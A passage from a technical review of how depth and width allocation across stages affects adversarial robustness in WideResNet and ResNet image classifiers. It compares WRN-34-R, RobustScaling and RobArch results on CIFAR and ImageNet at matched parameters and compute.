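| WRN-34-R | 8.3M, 8.5G | 35.2M, 9.0G | 24.5M, 1.6G | 68.1M, 19.1G |
| WRN-46-14 | 5.9M, 6.0G | 24.5M, 6.3G | 97.9M, 6.3G | 128M, 18.6G |

WRN-34-R has 26 million fewer parameters than WRN-34-12 in stage 3 and about 28 million more in stages 1 and 2. Removing the stage 3 weights cuts only 1.7G FLOPs. The 5.3 million extra weights in stage 1 add 5.5G, and the 22.5 million in stage 2 add 5.8G.

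The fair way to match networks in size depends on which resource is limited. Parameters determine the size of the stored model, while FLOPs are a better guide to training time. Memory use during training follows neither exactly. WRN-34-R's convolutions produce about 1.5 times as many output values per image as those of WRN-34-12, and training has to keep most of them for the backward pass. WRN-34-12 needs much less computation than WRN-34-R, which matters more than parameter count to someone limited by computing time.

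The mismatch also leaves the cause of the gain unclear. WRN-34-R has a narrower last stage and much wider early stages than the network it is compared with, and it uses twice as much computation per image. Any of these differences could make it more robust.

Hanxun Huang et al.'s scaling experiment provides some evidence at similar compute, although they don't use it this way. The 15-15-6 network, a smaller relative of WRN-34-R, needs 12% more compute than WRN-34-12. Its PGD-20 accuracy after SAT was 55.33%, against 53.09% for WRN-34-12 and 55.35% for WRN-34-R. Even 10-10-4, with half the compute of WRN-34-12, reached 54.99%. If those scores come from best checkpoints, as in the main comparison, the whole PGD-20 gain survives a match in compute. But this test combines SAT with PGD-20, the pairing that exaggerated the gain above, and the paper has no AutoAttack scores for the smaller relatives.

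### An independent retraining

Shihua Huang et al. provide the missing comparison for TRADES. They trained each network three times on each dataset and averaged the scores. They were proposing a rival design, so they had no incentive to favor WRN-34-R. The table gives clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy, with standard deviations for the latter.

| Network | Parameters | FLOPs | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
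|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5M | 9.60G | 84.93% | 51.97 ± 0.09% | 56.08% | 25.47 ± 0.10% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1M | 19.1G | 85.80% | 53.23 ± 0.07% | 58.78% | 26.31 ± 0.03% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128M | 18.6G | 85.22% | 52.63 ± 0.18% | 56.78% | 26.28 ± 0.03% |
| WRN-70-16 | 267M | 38.8G | 85.51% | 52.80 ± 0.14% | 56.93% | 26.12 ± 0.24% |

The original result holds at equal parameter counts. WRN-34-R beats WRN-34-12 by 1.26 pp on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 pp on CIFAR-100. Hanxun Huang et al. found gains of 1.63 and 0.38 pp with the same training method, so the average is about 1 pp in both studies. The new gaps are also many times larger than the spread between seeds, which could not be checked with the 2021 results.

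The gain is much smaller at equal compute. WRN-34-R leads WRN-46-14 by 0.60 pp on CIFAR-10 and by 0.03 pp on CIFAR-100, which is effectively a tie. Enlarging the uniform network from 9.6G to 18.6G recovers about half of WRN-34-R's gain on CIFAR-10 and nearly all of it on CIFAR-100. WRN-34-R still has the advantage of using just over half as many parameters as WRN-46-14.

On CIFAR-100, WRN-34-R leads WRN-46-14 at equal compute by 1.14 pp under PGD-20, but by only 0.06 pp under the 40-step CW attack and 0.03 pp under AutoAttack. PGD-20 can therefore overstate the reallocated network's advantage after TRADES as well as after SAT.

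Two results in the table still favour reallocation. First, WRN-34-R has 2.0 pp higher clean accuracy than WRN-46-14 on CIFAR-100, with the same AutoAttack score. A higher penalty weight in TRADES might turn part of that lead into robust accuracy, but Shihua Huang et al. used the same weight for every network and didn't test this. Second, uniform networks stop gaining robustness as they grow under AutoAttack too. WRN-70-16 has four times the parameters of WRN-34-R and twice its compute, yet it is less robust on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, none of the uniform networks they trained reached 53.23%.

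The comparison at matched compute is also imperfect evidence about stages. WRN-46-14 has seven blocks per stage and WRN-34-R has five, so they differ in depth as well as in how they divide their capacity. A uniform 34-layer network with the same compute would have a widening factor of about 17, and neither study trained one.

There is no such test for SAT and MART. In the supplement to the published paper, Shihua Huang et al. retrained the uniform networks with both methods but left out WRN-34-R. Their WRN-46-14 reached 53.67% under PGD-20 after SAT, 1.7 pp below the 55.35% that Hanxun Huang et al. reported for WRN-34-R. The gap may reflect an advantage for WRN-34-R at equal compute, but the two results come from different groups' code and rely on the weaker attack.

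All these scores come from a basic 100-epoch recipe and are far below the current best. In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results, was 73.71%, from a WRN-94-16 trained with 300 million extra synthetic images.

### Best and last checkpoints

A smaller last stage might also limit robust overfitting, the loss of robust accuracy late in training, since it leaves fewer weights in the part of the network where most of them usually sit. The two checkpoints in the main comparison allow a rough test. This is how far AutoAttack accuracy fell between the best checkpoint and the last one, in percentage points:

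| Dataset | Training | WRN-34-12 | WRN-34-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SAT | 3.12 | 3.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 3.35 | 2.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 3.53 | 2.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | SAT | 2.15 | 2.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 3.59 | 3.03 |

WRN-34-R lost less than the uniform network with TRADES and MART and slightly more with SAT. The SAT gap is larger under PGD-20, where WRN-34-R fell by 4.27 pp on CIFAR-10 and the uniform network fell by 3.17 pp. The differences in the table are under 1 pp and come from single runs, so they are weak evidence of any effect. At most, reallocation reduces robust overfitting under some training methods, and it clearly doesn't remove it.

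Stopping at the right epoch affected robustness more than the shape of the network did. In five of the six pairs, WRN-34-12 at its best checkpoint was more robust than WRN-34-R at its last. On CIFAR-10 with SAT, for example, WRN-34-12 scored 49.18% and WRN-34-R scored 46.75%.

Overfitting fell most clearly in the DARTS network, which lost 62% of its parameters. Between the best and last checkpoints, PGD-20 accuracy fell by 4.79 pp in the original network and 2.65 pp in the narrowed one, and the improvement under GAMA was similar. The narrowed network led by only 0.78 pp under PGD-20 at the best checkpoint but by 2.92 pp at the last, so most of its advantage appeared late in training. Overfitting also fell in VGG-11 and DenseNet-121, but by much less. These three networks became smaller, whereas WRN-34-R kept its parameter count and redistributed its parameters across stages, which may be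 why its results are more mixed. Repeated runs would help to separate the effects of shrinking and redistribution, but Shihua Huang et al. report only one score per network, averaged over seeds, and don't compare checkpoints.

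## At a fixed compute budget, should a network be deep and narrow, and how should its stages share it?

WRN-34-R beat a uniform network with the same number of parameters, but lost much of its lead when the uniform network also had the same compute. Shihua Huang et al. instead fixed the number of FLOPs and looked for the best way to allocate them, first to depth and width separately and then to both together.

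They trained their networks with TRADES, averaged the results over several seeds, and ranked the networks by accuracy under the 40-step CW attack (CW-40). The 2021 searches had used SAT and PGD-20, which together exaggerated the benefit of a narrow last stage. CW-40 is a better guide to accuracy under AutoAttack. For WRN-34-R and the four uniform networks in their main comparison, CIFAR-10 accuracy is always 1.5 to 1.7 pp higher under CW-40 than under AutoAttack, so the gaps between networks are similar under both attacks.

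### The depth grid and the width grid

In the first grid, each stage could have 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 or 11 blocks, which gives 343 networks with 16 to 70 layers. In the second, each stage could have a widening factor of 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16 or 20, which gives 512 networks. Each grid varied either depth or width and kept the other at its baseline setting.

To measure whether larger networks were more robust, they used Kendall's τ, which is the share of network pairs in which the larger one is more robust minus the share in which it is less robust. A value of 1 means that size predicts the robustness ranking perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't predict it at all. τ was 0.561 for depth and 0.220 for width. Ignoring ties, the deeper network in a pair was more robust about 78% of the time, and the wider one about 61% of the time.

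Shihua Huang et al. conclude that neither depth nor width correlates substantially with robustness. That is fair for width, but the correlation of 0.561 for depth shows a clear tendency and hints that extra compute helps more when used for depth. They also found that robust accuracy varied a lot at any given number of FLOPs, so the division among stages had to matter.

### How the best and worst networks divided their capacity

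They next ranked the networks within each level of total depth. This compares networks at nearly equal compute, because an ordinary block needs the same number of FLOPs in every stage when all stages have the same widening factor. The best networks spread most of their blocks evenly over the first two stages and had fewer in the third. The worst had more of their blocks in the third stage.

The width grid showed a similar pattern. The best networks had a small widening factor in stage 3 and larger ones in stages 1 and 2, especially stage 2. The worst had a wide stage 3 and a narrow stage 2.

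Networks with the same total width can differ in compute, because compute grows with the square of the widening factor. This difference can't explain the pattern, because networks like 10-14-6 ranked higher than networks like 10-6-14, and swapping the factors of stages 2 and 3 leaves compute almost unchanged.

Averaging over the top-ranked networks, Shihua Huang et al. arrived at two ratios:

- depth D1:D2:D3 = 2:2:1;
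- widening factors W1:W2:W3 = 2:2.5:1.

These proportions are averages, and few of the networks tested have them exactly. There is one in the depth grid (4-4-2) and two in the width grid (8-10-4 and 16-20-8). But an average over many good networks depends less on luck than the single best network does.

The width ratio is very close to the 2.5:2.5:1 of the 10-10-4 network from Hanxun Huang et al. (2021). Both groups made stage 2's widening factor 2.5 times that of stage 3, and they reached this number with different training losses and attacks, which is probably the best evidence for it. The later rule differs only in making stage 1 a little narrower. It would change WRN-34-R from 20-20-8 to 16-20-8 and save about 17% of the compute.

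The depth results are harder to compare because most of the best networks in 2021 had a single block in stage 3, while the later grid had at least two blocks in every stage.

### Trading width for depth

The two ratios fix the shape of a network but leave open whether to spend the budget on many thin layers or a few wide ones. For a WideResNet, a good approximation of the compute is

$$\text{FLOPs} \approx 4.7\ \text{million} \times (D_1W_1^2 + D_2W_2^2 + D_3W_3^2).$$

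The constant is the compute of one block with widening factor 1, which has two convolutions, each with 9 × 16 × 16 weights, on a 32×32 grid. It is the same in every stage, so doubling the depth doubles the compute and doubling the width quadruples it.

Shihua Huang et al. describe the trade with a single number, the depth share. If D is the total number of blocks and W is the sum of the three widening factors, the depth share is

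$$r_D = \frac{D}{D+W}.$$

They varied it from 0.3 to just under 0.95 while holding the FLOPs at a target. In their plots for 5G and 20G FLOPs, robust accuracy rose steadily as it increased to about 0.7, then fell quickly.

To see what these values mean, one can solve the FLOPs formula for a 5G network with the stage ratios above:

| Depth share | Total blocks | Channels in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
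| 0.3 | about 11 | about 380 |
| 0.5 | about 20 | about 280 |
| 0.7 | about 34 | about 210 |
| 0.9 | about 85 | about 140 |

The networks most researchers use are far from the peak. The depth share is 0.29 for WRN-28-10 and 0.41 for WRN-70-16. For WRN-34-R it is 0.24, which is lower than any value in the sweep.

An earlier experiment that did not vary the stages separately supports the preference for depth. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) compared two uniform networks on CIFAR-10, WRN-46-15 and WRN-28-20. Both took about five hours to train. By a count of their convolutions, each has about 21G FLOPs and 146 to 147 million parameters, so they differ almost only in depth and width. The deeper network was 0.96 pp more robust, and 0.66 pp more robust with 500,000 unlabelled images added to the training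 data.

Shihua Huang et al. cite earlier work that did not find this. Mok and co-authors saw no clear relationship between a network's depth or width and its robustness, and Zhu and co-authors concluded that depth helps only with certain initial weights.

The drop beyond 0.7 also has a parallel in *RobArch* (2023), which fixed the number of parameters instead of the FLOPs and made four-stage networks deeper and narrower step by step. Robustness improved until training broke down through catastrophic overfitting, in which the training loss suddenly drops, training accuracy jumps and robustness collapses. The two best networks showed an early sign of this, as the deeper one was 0.10 pp better at the two smaller perturbation limits but 0.49 pp worse at 8/255. However, catastrophic overfitting mostly affects training with one-step attacks, and Shihua Huang et al. trained with ten steps, so the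 drop in their curve may have another cause, such as very thin layers holding too little information.

### Building WRN-A1 from the rule

Shihua Huang et al.'s rule, RobustScaling, combines the two stage ratios with a depth share of 0.7 and a FLOPs target. The target is 5G for the smallest network, WRN-A1.

1. Write the depths as 2d, 2d and d, and the widening factors as 2w, 2.5w and w.
2. The depth share is then 5d / (5d + 5.5w). Setting it to 0.7 gives d ≈ 2.57w.
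3. The bracket in the FLOPs formula becomes (8 + 12.5 + 1)dw² = 21.5dw².
4. Setting the total to 5G FLOPs gives w ≈ 2.7 and d ≈ 6.9.
5. The depths round to 14-14-7. The widening factors come out at about 5.4, 6.7 and 2.7, which round to 5-7-3.

The rounded network has 35 blocks and widening factors that add up to 15, so its depth share is 35/50, or exactly 0.70. Counting its convolutions gives the parameters and FLOPs of each stage:

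| Stage | Blocks | Channels | Parameters | Share of parameters | FLOPs | Share of FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 80 | 1.6M | 8% | 1.6G | 32% |
| 2 | 14 | 224 | 12.4M | 66% | 3.2G | 62% |
| 3 | 7 | 192 | 4.7M | 25% | 0.3G | 6% |
| Total | 35 | | 18.7M | | 5.1G | |

Stage 3 has fewer channels than stage 2, 192 against 224, as in the 10-10-4 network and WRN-34-R.

The uniform network WRN-28-10 uses 5.2G of compute, about the same as WRN-A1. It has 36.5 million parameters, nearly twice as many as WRN-A1, and 76% of them are in stage 3. WRN-A1 has fewer because most of its weights are in stage 2, where the network applies each weight at 256 positions per image, compared with 64 in stage 3. Its lower parameter count is therefore a by-product of moving compute towards the middle of the network.

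The rule gives three larger networks in the same way:

| Network | Depth | Width | Channels | Parameters | FLOPs | Depth share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-A1 | 14-14-7 | 5-7-3 | 80-224-192 | 18.7M | 5.1G | 0.70 |
| WRN-A2 | 17-17-8 | 7-9-4 | 112-288-256 | 38.3M | 10.8G | 0.68 |
| WRN-A3 | 22-22-11 | 8-11-5 | 128-352-320 | 75.2M | 20.2G | 0.70 |
| WRN-A4 | 27-28-13 | 10-14-6 | 160-448-384 | 147M | 40.4G | 0.69 |

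With a constant depth share, depth and width each grow with the cube root of the compute. WRN-A4 has eight times the compute of WRN-A1 and is about twice as deep and twice as wide.

At the same FLOPs, a deeper network can take longer to run and need more memory. WRN-A1 has 74 layers and WRN-28-10 has 28, and a GPU has to run layers one after another. The convolutions of WRN-A1 also produce about 1.8 times as many output values per image, so training needs more memory. Someone with limited GPU memory might reasonably prefer a somewhat shallower network than the rule recommends.

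### WRN-A1 against much larger networks

Shihua Huang et al. report that WRN-A1 is about as robust as WRN-34-R and more robust than WRN-70-16. WRN-A1 has 3.6 times fewer parameters than WRN-34-R and needs 3.8 times fewer FLOPs, though they give 3.8 for both. It has 14 times fewer parameters than WRN-70-16 and needs about 8 times fewer FLOPs.

These multiples are large because accuracy rises slowly with compute in uniform networks, so a small gain in accuracy corresponds to a large saving in size. Under CW-40 on CIFAR-10, WRN-70-16 scores 54.52%, only 1.4 pp more than WRN-28-10 (53.15%), with more than seven times the compute. A comparison at equal compute is more informative. The paper plots WRN-A1's score without tabulating it, but a network that matches WRN-34-R (54.77%) is roughly 1.5 pp ahead of WRN-28-10. At about 40G FLOPs, the plot marks WRN-A4 as 1.8 pp ahead of WRN-70-16.

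That is still a larger gain than the 2021 rule gave at equal compute. Shihua Huang et al. also extended that rule to other depths, adding WRN-28-R, WRN-46-R and WRN-70-R to the original WRN-34-R. RobustScaling had the better trade-off between robustness and compute.

The paper's supplement partly shows how much of the 1.5 pp comes from dividing capacity among the stages and how much from making the network deeper and narrower. For small networks, Shihua Huang et al. found the full rule about 2 pp ahead of the depth ratio alone and about 1 pp ahead of the width ratio alone, again under CW-40. The depth-only network at this size has depth 5-5-2 and the usual widening factor of 10, while the width-only network has width 11-13-6 and the usual four blocks per stage. Both keep the low depth share of WRN-28-10.

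On these rounded figures, changing 4-4-4 to 5-5-2 gained little or nothing, changing the widths gained perhaps half a point, and the rest of the gain came with greater depth. The study did not include a uniform network with about 12 blocks per stage and a widening factor of 5 or 6, which would test this properly because it would be as deep and narrow as WRN-A1 without a smaller last stage.

### How much is scaling and how much is the new block?

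This study's best-known results are for the RobustResNets, which apply the same scaling rule to a different residual block, so their gains over other networks do not measure the effect of scaling alone. On CIFAR-10, RobustResNet-A1 has an AutoAttack accuracy of 54.42%, 2.8 pp above WRN-28-10 at the same compute. RobustResNet-A2 beats WRN-34-R by 2.3 pp with a little over half the compute.

The new block has a 3×3 convolution between two 1×1 convolutions, with normalisation and activation before each. It splits the 3×3 convolution into groups of channels, some of which pass their output to the next group. It also has a squeeze-and-excitation module, which multiplies each channel by a learned factor, and an extra shortcut around that module. Together, these changes to the basic block raised CW-40 accuracy by 3.3 pp in a uniform network with 11 blocks per stage and a widening factor of 16. The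 chained groups contributed the most, 1.4 pp.

Because that uniform network has about the same compute as WRN-A4, the study's results allow a two-by-two comparison on CIFAR-10:

| Block | Division among stages | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | CW-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Uniform (WRN-70-16) | 267M | 38.8G | 85.51% | 56.78% | 54.52% |
| Basic | RobustScaling (WRN-A4) | 147M | 40.4G | not tabulated | not tabulated | about 56.3% |
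| New | Uniform | 270M | 39.3G | 86.55% | 60.48% | 57.78% |
| New | RobustScaling (RobustResNet-A4) | 147M | 39.4G | 87.10% | 60.26% | 57.90% |

RobustScaling adds 1.8 pp of robust accuracy with the basic block but makes almost no difference with the new block, where accuracy rises by 0.12 pp under CW-40 and falls by 0.22 pp under PGD-20. The result is similar on CIFAR-100, with a gain of 0.13 pp under CW-40. In a large network with the new block, RobustScaling nearly halves the parameters and slightly raises clean accuracy (by 0.55 pp on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 pp on CIFAR-100), but it doesn't make the network more robust.

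Shihua Huang et al. also report rounded gains that sum to more than the combined gain. Relative to WideResNets under AutoAttack, they credit the block alone with about 3 pp, scaling alone with about 2.5 pp, and both together with over 3.5 pp. The gain credited to scaling therefore depends on whether it is applied before or after the block change. Scaling seems to matter more in small networks. At 5G FLOPs, RobustResNet-A1 leads WRN-28-10 by 2.6 pp under CW-40, and WRN-A1, which uses the basic block, achieves more than half of that gain.

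The size of the combined gain also depends on the training loss. Under PGD-20, RobustResNet-A1 leads WRN-28-10 by 5.2 pp after SAT, 2.8 pp after TRADES and 1.7 pp after MART. The SAT and MART tables include only the combined networks, so they can't show whether scaling alone works equally well with all three losses.

### Why this study found a joint rule and the earlier one did not

Hanxun Huang et al. had tried 25 combinations of good depths and good widths, and none beat just narrowing the last stage. The outcome probably differed mainly because all 25 networks had a widening factor of 10 in stages 1 and 2. Their depth shares ranged from 0.30 to 0.46, well below 0.7. Adding blocks also increased compute, since nothing else shrank to compensate.

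WRN-A1 has widening factors of only 5 and 7 in stages 1 and 2, and compensates with 14 blocks in each. The one-stage experiments also suggested keeping these stages wide, because narrowing either one at a fixed depth made the network less robust. A search that changes one thing at a time can't find a combination in which one change is harmful unless another comes with it.

Most of the 25 combinations also cut both the depth and the width of the last stage. RobustScaling reduces the last stage less, because stage 3 has half as many blocks as stage 2 and at least seven in each of the four networks above.

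This explanation is incomplete, because if robustness rises steadily between depth shares of 0.3 and 0.7, some of the 25 networks should have shown a gain, especially since they had more compute. Run-to-run noise in the earlier study could have hidden a small improvement. Nobody has rerun the 25 combinations with TRADES and a stronger attack.

The later search was not fully joint either. Shihua Huang et al. found the depth ratio and the width ratio in separate grids, then fixed both and varied only the depth share. The ratio that suits a network with wide layers and few blocks may not be best for a thin network with 35 blocks. Wang, Sapkota and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* that such fixed rules can't be optimal for every dataset, attack and compute budget.

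### What the 7:3 ratio means

The depth share adds a number of blocks to a sum of widening factors, which are different units. A widening factor is relative to the base channel counts of 16, 32 and 64. If Zagoruyko and Komodakis had chosen 8, 16 and 32, WRN-A1 would have widening factors of 10-14-6 and a depth share of 35/65, or 0.54. Counting convolutional layers instead of blocks, with the original base channels, would give 70/85, or 0.82. Neither change would alter the network or its robustness.

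The 7:3 ratio is an empirical fit for one family of networks with one way of counting, and there is no reason to expect the same number elsewhere. The underlying finding might carry over, though. At a given compute, a network much deeper and narrower than the usual WideResNet is more robust, up to a point.

Shihua Huang et al. say that RobustScaling can scale any architecture, including VGG and DenseNet. But they fitted the ratio with the basic block and used it unchanged for the RobustResNets, whose blocks have three convolutions instead of two and four times as many output channels for the same widening factor. The best depth share for that block could be quite different, which may be one reason scaling added no robustness with it at 40G FLOPs. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) similarly object in *Robust Principles* that the ratio is fixed and comes from three-stage WideResNets on CIFAR-10,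 whereas residual networks for ImageNet usually have four stages.

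## Does the rule carry over to four-stage networks on ImageNet?

The stage rules so far come from three-stage networks and 32×32 images. Residual networks for ImageNet usually have four stages, and the standard example is ResNet-50. Its stem, a large convolution followed by a pooling layer, shrinks a 224×224 image to a 56×56 grid. The four stages have 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks and work at 56×56, 28×28, 14×14 and 7×7. Each block has a 3×3 convolution between two 1×1 convolutions, and the 3×3 convolutions have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels in the four stages.

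Stage 4 holds 58% of ResNet-50's 25.6 million parameters but accounts for only 20% of its 4.1G FLOPs. This is the same kind of imbalance as in WRN-34-10, but milder.

Ten-step adversarial training on ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so the experiments on stages used Fast-AT, which replaces the ten steps with one gradient step from a random starting point and trains for only 15 epochs. Training a ResNet-50 this way takes under 13 hours. Most tests use PGD-10, a ten-step attack, with a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual limit on CIFAR.

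### A narrower last stage in ResNet-50

Hanxun Huang et al. ran one small test in their appendix. They cut the width of ResNet-50's last stage to 40%, as in their 10-10-4 network, then widened the whole network until it had as many parameters as before. The resulting network, ResNet-50-R, improved clean accuracy from 55.45% to 56.63% and accuracy under PGD-10 from 30.48% to 31.14%.

The gain in robust accuracy is 0.66 pp, based on one reported score per network. It is probably real, since Peng and colleagues later trained ResNet-50 three times with the same method and found a standard deviation of 0.15 pp. But it is small given the extra compute. Restoring the lost parameters requires multiplying every width by about 1.45, which raises the compute from 4.1G to roughly 7G FLOPs. Narrowing the last stage and widening the others therefore helped much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

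### The 36 depth layouts in RobArch

*RobArch* varied the depth of the stages instead. It kept ResNet-50's widths and sampled 36 depth layouts, nearly all with about 26 million parameters. Twenty-two layouts had four stages, eight had three, five had five and one had six. The study trained each network with Fast-AT and tested it on the full ImageNet validation set.

Among the four-stage networks, robust accuracy falls as the last stage gets deeper. These are averages over the study's full list of results:

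| Blocks in stage 4 | Networks | Average total blocks | Average PGD-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 24 | 32.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 26 | 31.6% |
| 3 | 6 | 18 | 30.9% |
| 4 | 7 | 14 | 29.9% |

The paper's rule is that depth should increase from stage 1 to stage 3 and then drop sharply, with stage 3 more than three times as deep as stage 4. The factor of three is an untuned choice. Four of the 22 networks follow the rule, and their robust accuracy averages 32.7%, compared with 30.7% for the other 18. The best, 5-8-13-1, reaches 33.33% versus 30.43% for ResNet-50, and its clean accuracy is 1.3 percentage points higher.

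The small last stage carries over from CIFAR, but the division among the other stages doesn't. Shihua Huang et al. gave stages 1 and 2 equal depth, while 5-8-13-1 has nearly half its blocks in stage 3. *RobArch* notes that RegNet, a family of networks designed for clean accuracy, already had this depth pattern.

As on CIFAR-10, compute confounds the comparison. Removing one block from stage 4 frees enough parameters to add several blocks elsewhere, but each ordinary block takes 0.22G FLOPs in any stage, so the networks with a short last stage need more compute. The 5-8-13-1 network needs 6.5G FLOPs, 59% more than ResNet-50.

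A few networks in the list allow fairer comparisons (the FLOPs follow from the block counts):

| Depth | Blocks | Parameters | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-4-6-3 (ResNet-50) | 16 | 25.56M | 4.1G | 56.09% | 30.43% |
| 2-9-13-1 | 25 | 25.78M | 6.1G | 57.89% | 32.84% |
| 2-13-8-2 | 25 | 25.78M | 6.1G | 55.86% | 30.96% |
| 5-8-13-1 | 27 | 25.71M | 6.5G | 57.35% | 33.33% |
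| 2-12-12-1 | 27 | 25.51M | 6.5G | 55.89% | 31.45% |
| 3-4-23-3 (ResNet-101) | 33 | 45M | 7.8G | 58.04% | 33.90% |

The 2-9-13-1 and 2-13-8-2 networks have exactly the same number of weights and the same compute. The second has five fewer blocks in stage 3, four more in stage 2 and one more in stage 4, and it is 1.9 pp less robust. That gap is many times the run-to-run variation that Peng and colleagues measured, so it is strong evidence that the division of blocks among stages matters on ImageNet too.

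But a short last stage is not enough by itself. Among the networks with 18 blocks, 1-1-15-1 scored 31.45%, slightly below the 31.70% of 2-8-5-3, which has three blocks in stage 4. The 2-12-12-1 and 5-8-13-1 networks both have a single block in stage 4 and use the same compute, but 2-12-12-1 scored 1.9 pp lower. On CIFAR-10, too, a short last stage helped only when the earlier stages were deep enough.

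Comparing with ResNet-101 gives a rough estimate of how much of the 2.9 pp gain comes from compute. Linear interpolation between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 gives about 32.7% at 6.5G FLOPs, so 5-8-13-1 is only about 0.6 pp ahead of an ordinary deeper ResNet at equal compute. It also has fewer parameters, 26 million against roughly 38 million for the interpolated ResNet. But ResNet-101 puts all of its extra blocks in stage 3, as the rule recommends, so this comparison understates the benefit of block placement.

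Varying the number of stages gave a clearer result. The three-stage networks have no 7×7 stage, and the best of them, 3-22-16, reached 33.24%, practically the same as 5-8-13-1. It needs 9.4G FLOPs, but 3-4-20 reached 32.95% with 6.3G. On ImageNet, a network can do without its coarsest stage if the other stages get its parameters. On CIFAR-10, where Hanxun Huang et al. did not reallocate the saved parameters, removing the last stage had lowered the score by about 2 pp. Networks with still coarser stages did worse on ImageNet, with scores between 26.0% and 29.9% for the five-stage networks and 20.0% for the six-stage one. The five- and six-stage networks are also shallow, with 16 blocks at most, because each block in a coarse stage uses so many parameters.

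### Trading width for depth until training collapses

The *RobArch* study next held the parameters at about 26 million and made networks with roughly the proportions of 5-8-13-1 steadily deeper and narrower. It also changed the widths, so that each stage is 1.5 times as wide as the one before instead of twice as wide, and split each 3×3 convolution into two groups of channels. The FLOPs below come from counting the convolutions:

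| Depth | 3×3 channels in stage 1 | FLOPs | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 at 4/255 | PGD-10 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-4-1 | 192 | 7.1G | 54.28% | 29.10% | 11.83% |
| 2-4-7-1 | 162 | 8.3G | 57.25% | 31.52% | 13.59% |
| 4-6-10-1 | 144 | 9.7G | 57.08% | 32.32% | 14.46% |
| 5-8-13-1 | 128 | 9.8G | 57.24% | 33.05% | 15.36% |
| 8-12-20-2 | 106 | 10.1G | 57.74% | 33.15% | 14.87% |
| 10-16-26-2 | 94 | 10.3G | 61.36% | 27.23% | 5.67% |
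| 20-32-52-4 | 68 | 10.6G | 55.76% | 31.31% | 13.03% |

Depth helps up to about 8-12-20-2. Part of the early gain may come from extra compute, but compute hardly changes from 4-6-10-1 onwards. More compute also doesn't guarantee more robustness. This version of 5-8-13-1 needs about 50% more compute than the version with ResNet-50's widths but scored slightly lower (33.05% against 33.33%).

At 10-16-26-2, clean accuracy rises by 3.6 pp while robust accuracy drops by 5.9 pp at 4/255 and by more than 9 pp at 8/255. *RobArch* attributes this to catastrophic overfitting. The network still resists the one-step attack it trains on, but attacks with more steps break it easily.

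The failure can be sudden. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked a small residual network on CIFAR-10 through it. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while the network still resisted the training attack. In a rerun with frequent checkpoints, most of the fall took about 75 batches, and clean accuracy rose during it. Pan found that the training loss changes very little between the robust weights and the collapsed ones, so training does little to push the weights back.

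*RobArch* concludes that a designer should deepen a network until this happens and then stop. The study's own results suggest that depth is only one of several triggers:

- The 20-32-52-4 network is twice as deep as the one that collapsed, yet it shows no sign of collapse.
- A network with the same 10-16-26-2 depth but 104 million parameters reached 42.85% without collapsing.
- ResNet-50 itself collapsed, at its normal depth, when the first convolution used 3×3 or 5×5 filters instead of 7×7. Its accuracy under PGD-10 fell below 1%.

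Work on smaller images also points to other triggers. *ZeroGrad* (2021) proposes a countermeasure that needed a stronger setting for WRN-34-10 than for a smaller residual network, and attributes this to the larger number of filters. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) found that the early layers distort sooner and more severely than the later ones, which fits the sensitivity to the first convolution.

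Collapse also depends partly on chance. One of Pan's training methods collapsed in half of its runs on CIFAR-10 with nothing changed between them, so a single collapsed run is weak evidence about an architecture. Pan prevented the collapse, on images of up to 64×64 pixels, by resetting the weights to their running average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images dropped. Repeating the depth series with that safeguard would show how 10-16-26-2 compares when it trains normally.

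Depth may still have an ordinary limit. The 20-32-52-4 network scored 1.8 pp less than 8-12-20-2, and its clean accuracy also fell, which does not fit catastrophic overfitting. The decline resembles the one Shihua Huang et al. saw with ten-step training beyond their 7:3 ratio of depth to width.

Whether deepening or widening worked better also depended on the network's size. When the full *RobArch* network grew from 26 to 46 million parameters, deepening it to 7-11-18-1 gave 42.06% and widening it gave 41.43%. When it grew from 46 to 104 million, widening gave 43.81%, and the two deeper networks gave 43.09% and 42.85%.

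### The WD ratio

Peng and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *RobArch*, wanted a rule that would apply to any number of stages. Their width-depth ratio, or WD ratio, for a network with n stages is

$$r_{WD} = \frac{W_1/D_1 + W_2/D_2 + \dots + W_{n-1}/D_{n-1}}{n-1}$$

where D is the number of blocks in a stage and W is the number of channels in its 3×3 convolutions (a channel count, not a widening factor). A low ratio means a deep and narrow network. The sum stops before the last stage because earlier work had found that reducing that stage's capacity improves robustness. The formula takes this finding as given, so the ratio can't test it. Two networks with very different last stages can have the same WD ratio.

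In the first three stages of ResNet-50, the ratios of width to depth are 64/3, 128/4 and 256/6, or 21.3, 32 and 42.7, which average 32. For a network with depths 5-8-13-1 and widths 36-72-140-270, the first three ratios are 7.2, 9 and 10.8, which average about 9.

To find the best range for the ratio, Peng and colleagues randomly sampled networks with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks per stage and up to 1,000 channels, all about the size of ResNet-50. Clean and robust accuracy both tended to rise as the ratio fell, until training became unstable near a ratio of zero. They took the most accurate tenth of the networks at each of three perturbation limits (2/255, 4/255 and 8/255) and kept the range common to all three, 7.5 to 13.5.

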